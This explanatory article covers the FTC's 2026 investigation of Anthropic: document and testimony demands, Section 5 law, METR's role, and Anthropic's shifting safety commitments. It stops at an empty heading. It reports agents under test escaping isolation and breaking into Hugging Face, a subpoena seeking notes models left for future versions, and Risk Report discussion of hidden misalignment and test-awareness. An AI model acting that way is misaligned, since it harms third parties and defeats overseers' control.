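# Anthropic's safety claims and the FTC's 2026 consumer-protection investigation

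## The investigation, the company and the law in outline

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the AI company Anthropic to hand over internal documents, and twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Both demands are part of a wider investigation of AI developers over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general consumer-protection law that forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It has not accused Anthropic of breaking that law.

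Anthropic presents safety as central to its work, and it must now show a consumer-protection agency what it promised and what it did. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, the Axios reporter Curi (2026) wrote that the agency wants marketing materials and documents on safeguards, the measures a developer uses to prevent harm by its models, such as tests, access limits, monitoring and security. With both, FTC lawyers could compare the company's safety claims (its public statements about how safe its models are or how carefully it develops them) with its conduct. The text of the demands is not public, so it is only an inference that they intend to do this. Other large AI developers publish similar statements, so any FTC view on which statements count as promises would affect them too.

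### The parties

The FTC is the US government's consumer-protection agency and one of its two main antitrust enforcers. In January 2024, it sent subpoenas for a study of more than $19 billion in investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in AI developers including Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). In September 2025, it examined chatbots and children. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025), the agency wanted to know how chatbot companies make money from users' attention and how they disclose their data collection. The orders of October 2026 are a different kind of instrument, which Curi describes as a way to gather evidence ahead of possible litigation.

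Andrew Ferguson has chaired the FTC since January 2025, when President Donald Trump appointed him. He distrusts the AI industry's requests for new regulation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported his view that AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. But *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, a week before the investigation became public, he suggested developers should be liable for the harm if their instructions to AI agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in 2026 to deal with advanced AI.

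Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by a group of former OpenAI employees. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own products. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes a version of Claude for financial advisers, with Charles Schwab among its early partners. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On the same page, the company calls its structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

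Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven co-founders; his sister Daniela Amodei, also a co-founder, is its president. He often speaks in public about the dangers of AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists his reputation among the risks that Anthropic describes to investors. In the same filing, the company warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic therefore tells the public both that the technology is dangerous and that the company develops it carefully, and a consumer might reasonably take away either message or both.

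OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, received a document demand on the same day as Anthropic. The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models. METR has little to sell to consumers, but it may hold useful evidence. Deutscher (2026) noted in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that METR helped OpenAI look into a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents and that Anthropic hired it to review incidents involving Claude.

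### How the investigation unfolded

The FTC opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and did not announce it. Walker places the start before OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Capelouto and Gold (2026) give the same order of events in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The official who spoke to Reuters was slightly less definite, saying that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face attack and that the attack made the matter more urgent. If the investigation did come first, the FTC had some other reason for it, which no official has publicly explained.

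The New York Post first reported the investigation on 30 September 2026, and FTC officials confirmed it to several other news organisations within hours. The officials said the demands were still to come. On 29 September, representatives of the leading AI companies had been at the White House to sign a self-policing pledge with Trump.

The FTC sent the first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on Wednesday 14 October. They were civil investigative demands, compulsory orders much like subpoenas, which the FTC can use to obtain documents, written answers or testimony. In this case it asked for documents. Curi reported the demands the next morning.

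Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported on Monday 26 October that the FTC had sent demands that day for Anthropic executives to testify. Anthropic made its S-1 public and pitched its shares to investors the same day. In the filing, the company disclosed the document demand and warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It listed the inquiry among its open matters with Washington, which also include a court fight with the Pentagon, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

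The testimony demands appear to be the latest step on the public record as of early December 2026. No complaint, settlement or announced closure has come to light, although investigations of this kind can continue for a long time without any public sign.

### What Section 5 forbids

Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts to Section 5 in 1938 and worded it generally, so it covers sellers of AI models just as it covers sellers of mattresses. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A shop deceives customers if it sells a bicycle helmet as crash-tested when nobody has tested it. Conduct is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A phone company treats customers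 unfairly if it bills them for services they never ordered, even if it never told them anything false. The FTC needs to prove only deception or unfairness, not both, to show a violation. An AI developer that advertises better safeguards than it has could therefore deceive customers even if its safeguards are excellent, and being candid about poor safeguards would not rule out an unfairness claim if they led to serious harm.

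Section 5 lets the FTC act against particular conduct, and the agency must then prove its case in court or in its own administrative proceedings. AI developers do not need the FTC's approval to release a model, whereas drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new medicine in the United States. The FTC does not certify models or set a level of safety that they must reach before release. Curi reported in October that Ferguson had echoed other officials' view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. To enforce that view under Section 5, he would have to tie it to something a company told consumers or to an injury that meets the test for unfairness. If the FTC closed this investigation without acting, it would not be declaring Claude safe.

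Relying on an old, general law suits the administration's policy. Trump has resisted new AI regulation but, according to Reuters, has said the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. Vice President JD Vance said much the same on the day of the White House pledge. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) treats the investigation as a useful talking point for officials who oppose a new regulatory framework. This political reading has no bearing on whether any company broke the law, but it may help explain why the first federal inquiry into runaway AI agents came from a consumer-protection agency.

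### What is confirmed, and what is not

The FTC has confirmed little. On 30 September, a spokesperson told Axios that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks from their products. In mid-October, a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, as reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and said they were meant to gather information about potential consumer-protection violations, but declined to comment further. On 26 October, a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies, but did not name those individuals or companies.

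Anthropic is the other party that has spoken under its own name. It did not immediately respond to reporters on 30 September, but according to Almazora, it acknowledged in the S-1 a demand for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Although this is the recipient's own summary, it is good evidence of the subjects involved, because a company that misstates such a matter to investors risks liability under securities law.

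Much of the remaining detail comes from unnamed sources, some better placed to know than others. Reuters, Semafor and the Washington Post each relied on an FTC official; the Post's source asked for anonymity because the agency had not made the investigation public. An FTC official can speak with some authority about the agency's plans, including its plan to demand information from METR. Curi's account of the October documents, including their length (more than 50 pages each) and the categories of material they cover, depends on one "person familiar", whose position she does not give. Deutscher relayed a still weaker claim from the New York Times, whose source thought the FTC would "probably" examine whether rogue agents had harmed consumers. ABC News' first report, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), cited only a source familiar with the investigations.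 ABC later cited a senior FTC official, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a summary of the early coverage.

The coverage does not establish whether FTC staff have a deception theory about Anthropic, an unfairness theory, both or neither. Nearly all of it uses the phrase "unfair or deceptive", but that is the language of the statute and may not describe what the FTC suspects. Bot Mutiny relays an ABC News report that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. Curi uses the phrase to describe the agency's general authority, which extends to matters as ordinary as how a company charges for its services.

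Several other things are unknown:

- which statements by Anthropic or Amodei, if any, have drawn the staff's attention;
- which executives must testify, and whether Amodei is one of them;
- when the documents and testimony are due;
- which companies the investigation covers besides Anthropic and OpenAI, and whether METR has yet received a demand.

The text of the demands could still become public. A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it, and the agency's rules ordinarily place such petitions on the public record. A lawsuit would also reveal much of what FTC staff had been looking for.

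The FTC has not accused Anthropic of breaking the law. In an investigation, it can demand documents from a company to find out whether anything is wrong, and it can close the file if it finds nothing. It makes an accusation when its commissioners vote for a complaint, which requires "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. OpenAI, by contrast, faced specific public allegations in the same weeks, which it can answer in court. On 29 September a public-interest law group sued it over the Hugging Face attack, alleging an unfair business practice. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its first demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

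## What the October demands ask for, and why

The FTC ordered four kinds of documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the source who spoke to Curi: records of security incidents, records of safeguarding practices, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. The subjects Anthropic listed in its S-1 fit three of these categories. The company did not mention marketing, though "consumer protection" in its list could cover it. Curi listed the four categories again on 26 October without naming a source. Axios may have had further confirmation by then, or it may have been restating its own story. The marketing request is therefore the least well supported of the four, but it matters most for a deception case.

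Many of the more than 50 pages in each demand are probably definitions and instructions. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), sent to OpenAI in August, has almost six pages of preliminaries before its sixteen requests, which take up less than two pages. A demand that the FTC sent to OpenAI in 2023 was 20 pages long, according to TheWrap's *FTC to Investigate ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Over Consumer Harm*. The greater length of the 2026 demands suggests a broad inquiry, but nobody outside it can tell which of the four categories takes up the most space.

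### Why ask for marketing and safeguard records together

The FTC has not published its reasons for demanding both marketing materials and safeguard records, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, a deception case needs both, because marketing materials are evidence of the message consumers received, while safeguard records are evidence of what the company did and what its staff knew at the time.

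Suppose a developer's website says that outside experts test every model before release. FTC lawyers need the web page to establish what the company promised and the testing records to check whether it was true. If the records show that the company released one model before the experts had finished, the claim was false for that model. If a manager had pointed this out in an email before the page went up, the company would also find it hard to call the error an oversight. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead, but it expects an advertiser to have evidence for a factual claim before making it (substantiation), and that evidence would be in internal records.

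Incident records fit the same scheme. An incident shows how a safeguard performs in practice, and engineers usually write down afterwards why it failed and who had known about the weakness. A privacy policy is itself a set of promises. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* points out that the FTC has long acted against companies whose public statements on privacy were false or left out material facts.

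ArentFox Schiff's lawyers drew much the same inference from the safety questions in the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI. They thought the FTC could use the answers in enforcement if they were inconsistent with what OpenAI had told the public. They also saw a more innocent purpose, to learn how a new technology worked. Both purposes could apply again in 2026.

Alabama's lawyers issued their subpoena under a deceptive trade practices law after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They asked who had run the tests, what safety measures were in place, which employees had raised concerns, what damage followed and whether there had been similar incidents. They also asked for any notes that a model had left for future versions of itself. Unlike the FTC, they did not ask for advertising or anything else OpenAI had told consumers about safety. Investigators evidently don't need marketing materials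 to understand an incident, so the FTC's request for them suggests that it is interested in what the companies promised.

This is only modest evidence, because the FTC could have other uses for the same material. Marketing also matters to an unfairness case, because whether consumers could reasonably avoid an injury depends partly on the warnings they received. The request may also be routine. The FTC has described false or unsubstantiated claims about what a product can do as its "bread and butter", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and an agency that regularly pursues such claims might ask any company for its advertisements.

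Anyone can also read published marketing online, but the FTC needs a demand to get the material behind it, such as drafts, comments from the engineers or lawyers who reviewed a claim, sales presentations to business customers, and research on how readers understood the wording. Softening or dropping a claim because staff doubted it would count in a company's favour, while publishing it over their objections would count against the company.

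### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The closest public model for the October demands is the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI. The Washington Post published a partly redacted copy on 13 July of that year. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, reports 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC said it was investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy and data security, and risks of harm to consumers, "including reputational harm". By law, every civil investigative demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the legal provision that applies. Anthropic's copy should therefore include a similar description, which may be broad but would still be the best available clue to the FTC's theory.

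Frankfurt Kurnit found the focus on advertising particularly striking. One of the four requests it listed was for all advertisements or public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products. "Public statements" covers much more than paid advertising and could include blog posts and interviews. If the FTC defined marketing materials as broadly in October, Anthropic would have to search through much more than its advertisements.

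The FTC also asked for everything OpenAI had told people about the limitations and risks of its products. This would often include safety claims, since they usually describe a risk and what the company has done about it. Such disclosures can help the company as well as the FTC, because a clear warning next to a bold claim may correct the impression the claim gives, though a warning on a page few customers open probably won't.

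The third request was for research or other efforts to assess how well consumers understood the products. Deception depends on the net impression, the message that a reasonable consumer takes from a statement as a whole, and a company's own surveys can be very good evidence of that impression. A survey showing that most users understood a chatbot's limits would give its maker a strong defence, while one showing that most wrongly believed someone had checked its answers would weaken the maker's case. The remaining request covered marketing to business customers, which would matter for Anthropic because so many businesses build Claude into their own products.

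On safety, the FTC asked OpenAI to describe how it assessed risks before releasing a new model. It also asked for complaints about the "safety challenges" in the GPT-4 system card, which described the model's risks. According to ArentFox Schiff, these challenges range from false answers and disinformation to the spread of weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The FTC could similarly ask Anthropic for complaints about the risks described in the system cards for its Claude models.

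The security questions began with a March 2023 bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and some payment information. The FTC asked how many people were affected and how OpenAI responded. It also asked about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text so a model ignores its rules. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the FTC would consider whether to seek money from OpenAI.

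Senator Ted Cruz objected to the demand in a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023). He argued that Congress had not authorised the FTC to pursue some of these issues, and complained that the agency was telling OpenAI to "snitch on" users who had got round ChatGPT's filters. He asked for answers by 25 September 2023.

More than three years later, the investigation has produced no known complaint, settlement or closing letter. Wayne (2025), in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, requested the agency's investigative file on OpenAI under the Freedom of Information Act, although he described the case as one about anticompetitive practices. The public page for his request gave no estimated completion date. The FTC publishes a closing letter in only some of the cases it drops, so the lack of one does not show whether the investigation is still open. The agency may have found nothing wrong,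 lost interest when its leadership changed in January 2025, or never formally closed the file. The 2023 demand covered advertising, safety and security in detail but has led to no public case, so the similar breadth of the October demands is a poor guide to how they will end.

### How a demand differs from a study

In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC sent orders to seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, especially to children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it carry out wide-ranging studies "that do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". Anthropic was not a recipient, but it had received a 6(b) order for the FTC's January 2024 study of AI investments.

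Companies must answer a Section 6(b) order just as they must answer a civil investigative demand. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the chatbot companies 45 days to reply and required an official of each company to swear to the answers. The two tools differ mainly in purpose. The FTC uses 6(b) orders for studies, in which it gathers comparable information from several companies and may publish a report on the industry, with confidential business details only in aggregate or anonymous form. It uses civil investigative demands to gather evidence about a possible violation, and can use that evidence in a case against the recipient. By choosing demands in October 2026, the FTC signalled that it was considering whether particular companies had broken the law.

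The two powers overlap somewhat in practice. In the chatbot order, the FTC told companies to identify any answers they had already given to an earlier order or demand, so that staff could find them. A study can also lead officials to open an investigation.

The chatbot order is useful here mainly because its full list of questions is public, and they cover both public statements and internal safety records, much as the October demands reportedly do. In item 9, the FTC asked where, when and how prominently each company had made statements about its chatbot's reliability, limitations and risks, and requested a copy of every materially different advertisement or disclosure. For the period before release, items 11 and 12 required the companies to describe how they tested their products, state what standards a product had to meet, and give the job title of whoever approved it. The companies also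 had to list each protective measure they had considered and explain why they rejected any of them. Items 13 and 14 covered monitoring and protective measures after release.

A rejected measure can be important evidence because it suggests that the company knew of a risk and made a choice about it. When the FTC sent the orders, Commissioner Mark Meador issued a statement citing news articles that suggested companies had in some cases known of the risks to young users and not disclosed them. The FTC, under the same chairman, may well have asked Anthropic similar questions a year later.

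### How a civil investigative demand works

Before FTC staff can send a demand, the commissioners must pass a resolution authorising compulsory orders for that kind of investigation, and one of them must then sign the demand. In November 2023, the FTC voted 3-0 for a resolution covering products and services that use AI or are said to use it. The resolution lasts ten years and allows staff to obtain documents, information and testimony without asking for a new resolution each time. It clearly covers Claude. The FTC has not said whether it relied on this resolution in October or passed another one.

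The agency then serves the demand on the company, with a date for the response. From that point the company must keep any relevant records, even if it would normally delete them. Under the FTC's rules, the company's lawyers must meet the agency's staff within 14 days, or sooner if the deadline for a formal objection comes first. At this meeting they can negotiate which employees' files to search, which years to cover and what to hand over first. Staff often agree to accept documents in batches or to narrow a broad request, so Anthropic may eventually hand over much less than the original demand covers.

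If the two sides cannot agree, the company can petition to limit or quash the demand, normally within 20 days of service. If the FTC served Anthropic on 14 October, the deadline to petition against the document demand was 3 November, unless the agency extended it. The company might argue that a request is too broad or burdensome, is irrelevant to the investigation, or intrudes on confidential legal advice. It generally cannot raise an objection it did not mention at the meeting with staff. The commissioners decide the petition themselves, and they seldom side with the company.

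A company that loses can still refuse to comply. The FTC cannot punish it for ignoring a demand and has to ask a federal judge for an order, so the company risks contempt of court only if it disobeys the judge. Courts usually enforce these demands. Since the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, they have mainly asked whether the investigation is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. A company can also argue that the agency is punishing it for its speech. Techdirt reported that in May 2026 a federal court found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment.

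The FTC must keep the material it receives confidential while it investigates. Members of the public cannot obtain it with a Freedom of Information Act request, though the agency can share it with Congress and other law enforcement bodies, and can use it in court. The restrictions do not bind the recipient, so Anthropic was free to describe the demand in its S-1 and could publish the whole text. The FTC has been unusually open about this investigation. ArentFox Schiff wrote in 2023 that outsiders rarely learn that such an investigation exists until the FTC closes it or brings a case, but in 2026 the agency's officials confirmed this one before they had sent any demands.

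### What executives can add to documents

FTC lawyers take testimony in a private hearing without a judge. The witness answers under oath, and a court reporter makes a transcript. The witness can bring a lawyer and decline to reveal privileged information. Lying about something important is a crime.

The FTC can demand testimony from a named person, or it can send the company a list of topics and let the company choose who speaks for it. Curi reported that the demands were for Anthropic executives to testify, which is consistent with either. Amodei would have to appear if the FTC named him, but Anthropic could send someone else to answer a list of topics.

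Testimony is most useful for facts that the documents don't record. Someone at a company decided that a safety claim was accurate enough to publish, perhaps in a conversation that left no record. FTC lawyers can ask who approved the wording, what that person had read about the safeguards, and whether anyone disagreed. They can also ask what the company meant by a term such as "safe" or "rigorous testing", although the legal test is what consumers would understand, not what the speaker meant. The answers also commit the company to one account, because the FTC can produce the transcript if the company later tells a court something different.

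The executives benefit too, because they can explain the documents. An alarming email may be one engineer's view of a problem that colleagues fixed the next day, and FTC lawyers who had only the email might not learn of the fix. A well-prepared witness can also say very little, and "I do not recall" is a common answer to questions about old meetings.

The timing gives little reason to think staff had already found something damaging. The FTC sent the testimony demands only twelve days after it ordered the documents, when it could hardly have received and read more than a small part of them. Colaco (2026), in *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, also reported that on 30 September, before either set of demands, a senior FTC official had spoken of compelling executives to testify. The new demands look more like the next step in a plan officials had already announced than the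 escalation Curi called them.

### Why the FTC would seek records from METR

According to Colaco, the official said the FTC would also demand information and testimony from the evaluator METR, as well as from the developers. Curi's source said in mid-October that demands to "third party AI organizations" would follow later. METR is more likely to be a witness than a suspect, although The Next Web's *FTC opens probe into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs* (2026) counts it among the labs under investigation. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant information, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. Its power to bring Section 5 cases against nonprofits such as METR is limited, because the act mostly covers organisations that work for their own profit or that of their members. That limit doesn't rule out every case, and the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit in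 June 2026.

METR is valuable as a witness because it worked inside both companies' incident investigations. Its published findings on Anthropic are already available to the FTC, so the agency would gain most from unpublished material, such as drafts, notes, and correspondence with the company, which it could compare with Anthropic's own records. If METR had sent Anthropic a warning that was missing from the company's documents, FTC staff would want to know why. The date of the warning would also matter, because Anthropic could not say it was unaware of a problem after an outside expert had described it in writing.

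The FTC could also use METR's records to check what a company says about outside review. A consumer who reads that independent experts examined a model may assume they had full access and could publish whatever they found. FTC lawyers could read the agreement between METR and the company to see who set the questions, what METR was allowed to examine, and whether the company could remove anything from the final report. Depending on the answers, METR's evidence could strongly support Anthropic's claims or seriously undermine them.

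METR depends on AI companies for access to their models and staff, so it is not a fully independent witness. An ordinary confidentiality agreement with Anthropic would not excuse METR from answering a federal demand, but Anthropic might be able to claim privilege over any work its lawyers commissioned in order to give legal advice. Other evaluators are likely to watch how the FTC treats METR. If cooperating with a developer can lead to a federal demand for an evaluator's private notes, some evaluators may write less down, and developers may become more careful about what they let evaluators see.

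## What Anthropic and Dario Amodei have said about safety

Anthropic's public statements on safety range from a slogan in its website footer to promises with deadlines, and FTC lawyers would find some much easier to check against its records than others. The statements fall into five kinds: mission statements, factual claims about a product or its tests, promises about future conduct, comparisons with rivals, and forecasts or opinions. A factual claim is either true or false when the company makes it. A promise is harder to judge because circumstances may change before it is due, and a mission statement can hardly be false unless the company never meant it.

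### How Anthropic describes itself and Claude

On the page announcing its S-1 in October, Anthropic (2026) calls itself "an AI safety and research company" working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". It has used these phrases since at least June, when the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026) quoted them. The footer of Anthropic's page has a shorter description, "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier". Amodei's personal website describes the company as dedicated to building AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe", using the stronger word "safe" instead of "reliable".

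All of these statements describe the company's mission to anyone who looks it up, but the footer slogan also mentions products. In the AI industry, "the frontier" means the most capable models, so an expert may read the slogan as a remark about research on advanced systems, while a customer may take it to mean that Claude is safer than other chatbots. Anthropic could easily support the first reading, but it would need comparative tests to support the second, unless a court dismissed the slogan as puffery (vague praise that no reasonable consumer would rely on).

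Anthropic makes a more definite claim to investors on the cover of its S-1, where it says it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to help balance its goals. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust, and that it looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An investor could check the trust's powers in the company's charter, but not how the trustees would use them in a crisis.

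Anthropic's best-known advertising of 2026 had little to do with safety. Its Super Bowl campaign in February made fun of chatbots that slip advertisements into their advice, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The line was a dig at OpenAI, which had just announced plans for ads in ChatGPT, and a promise that any user could check by opening the app. Anthropic does mention safety in notices to existing customers. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it said it was expanding its safeguards "to prevent new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography". Here "prevent" describes the purpose of the change and doesn't guarantee the result.

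Privacy promises tend to be easier to check. In August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether it could train models on their chats. It said that if they agreed, it would keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. A regulator could compare both statements with the company's systems. Privacy can conflict with safety, because a developer that deletes conversations quickly has less chance of spotting misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic reported finishing an internal study of how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Mowshowitz listed data-retention issues with its Claude Fable model, which the company discusses in the S-1, among the problems behind a weak third quarter.

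### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's most detailed promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. It published the first version in September 2023. The company wrote the policy mainly for governments, other developers and its own staff, but anyone can read it online.

The first version used "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered its models at the time and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, but Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage that later caused most of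 the argument, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024 and presented it as a more flexible approach. It restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research itself. It also relaxed several requirements:

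- Full evaluations could be six months apart instead of three.
- ASL-2 no longer included protection against distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.
- A model that could copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger more testing, where earlier it would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically.

At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully kept to the first version. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but it also lengthened the interval between evaluations after failing to meet it.

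In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time the company built models at the level below. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safeguards, than through theft. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, shortly after relaxing the standard. Even after this change, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the stricter safeguards were in place.

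Anthropic published Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. The company now separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It also introduced two publications. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals, which Anthropic (2026) described as public targets it would grade itself against rather than "hard commitments". The Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the dangers of Anthropic's models.

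Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had become less interested in regulating AI, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

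The main news in the announcement was the end of the pause commitment, but the word "pause" does not appear in it. Someone who read only the announcement would have to read carefully to work out that the old guarantee was gone. Anthropic was more direct with the press. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay new models that outpaced its safeguards, and blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation.

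Opinions differed on how serious this was. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment without lowering any existing safeguards. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic insider replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had even mentioned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post said that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to them as conditional on what other companies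 did.

Anthropic's own account supports the critic on what the old policy promised. Anthropic writes in the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the previous policy committed it to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The insider is right that the company had kept the power to change the policy. The promise was therefore unconditional while it lasted, but many readers probably missed that Anthropic could withdraw it.

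Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it.

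Later versions made smaller changes. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, reduced access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public version. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as current.

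The policy still makes some firm promises. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. FTC staff could check each promise in the company's files. Many other passages are qualified. For example, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on weapons but "cannot make guarantees" because attackers adapt.

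### What Anthropic reports about its tests

Anthropic publishes system cards with its major models, mainly for researchers and technically minded customers. These contain many of the company's most specific factual claims. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A regulator could check whether Anthropic ran the tests it described, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic's judgement was wrong.

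Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable model. It published one for Opus 4.6, as promised.

The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August 2026 deals largely with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that expected harm from misalignment it knows about "is low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed "is very unlikely". If hidden misalignment of this kind exists, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would limit catastrophic harm. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models may be more capable of acting covertly than it believes, or may more often recognise when someone is testing them. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment. The report's overall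 judgement is heavily qualified, and anyone who repeats only "is low" from a heading omits most of the qualifications.

One goal in the roadmap began as a promise and became a factual claim. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic did the comparison itself, so a regulator would want the underlying results, but the claim is clear enough to prove or disprove.

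### Amodei's promises and comparisons

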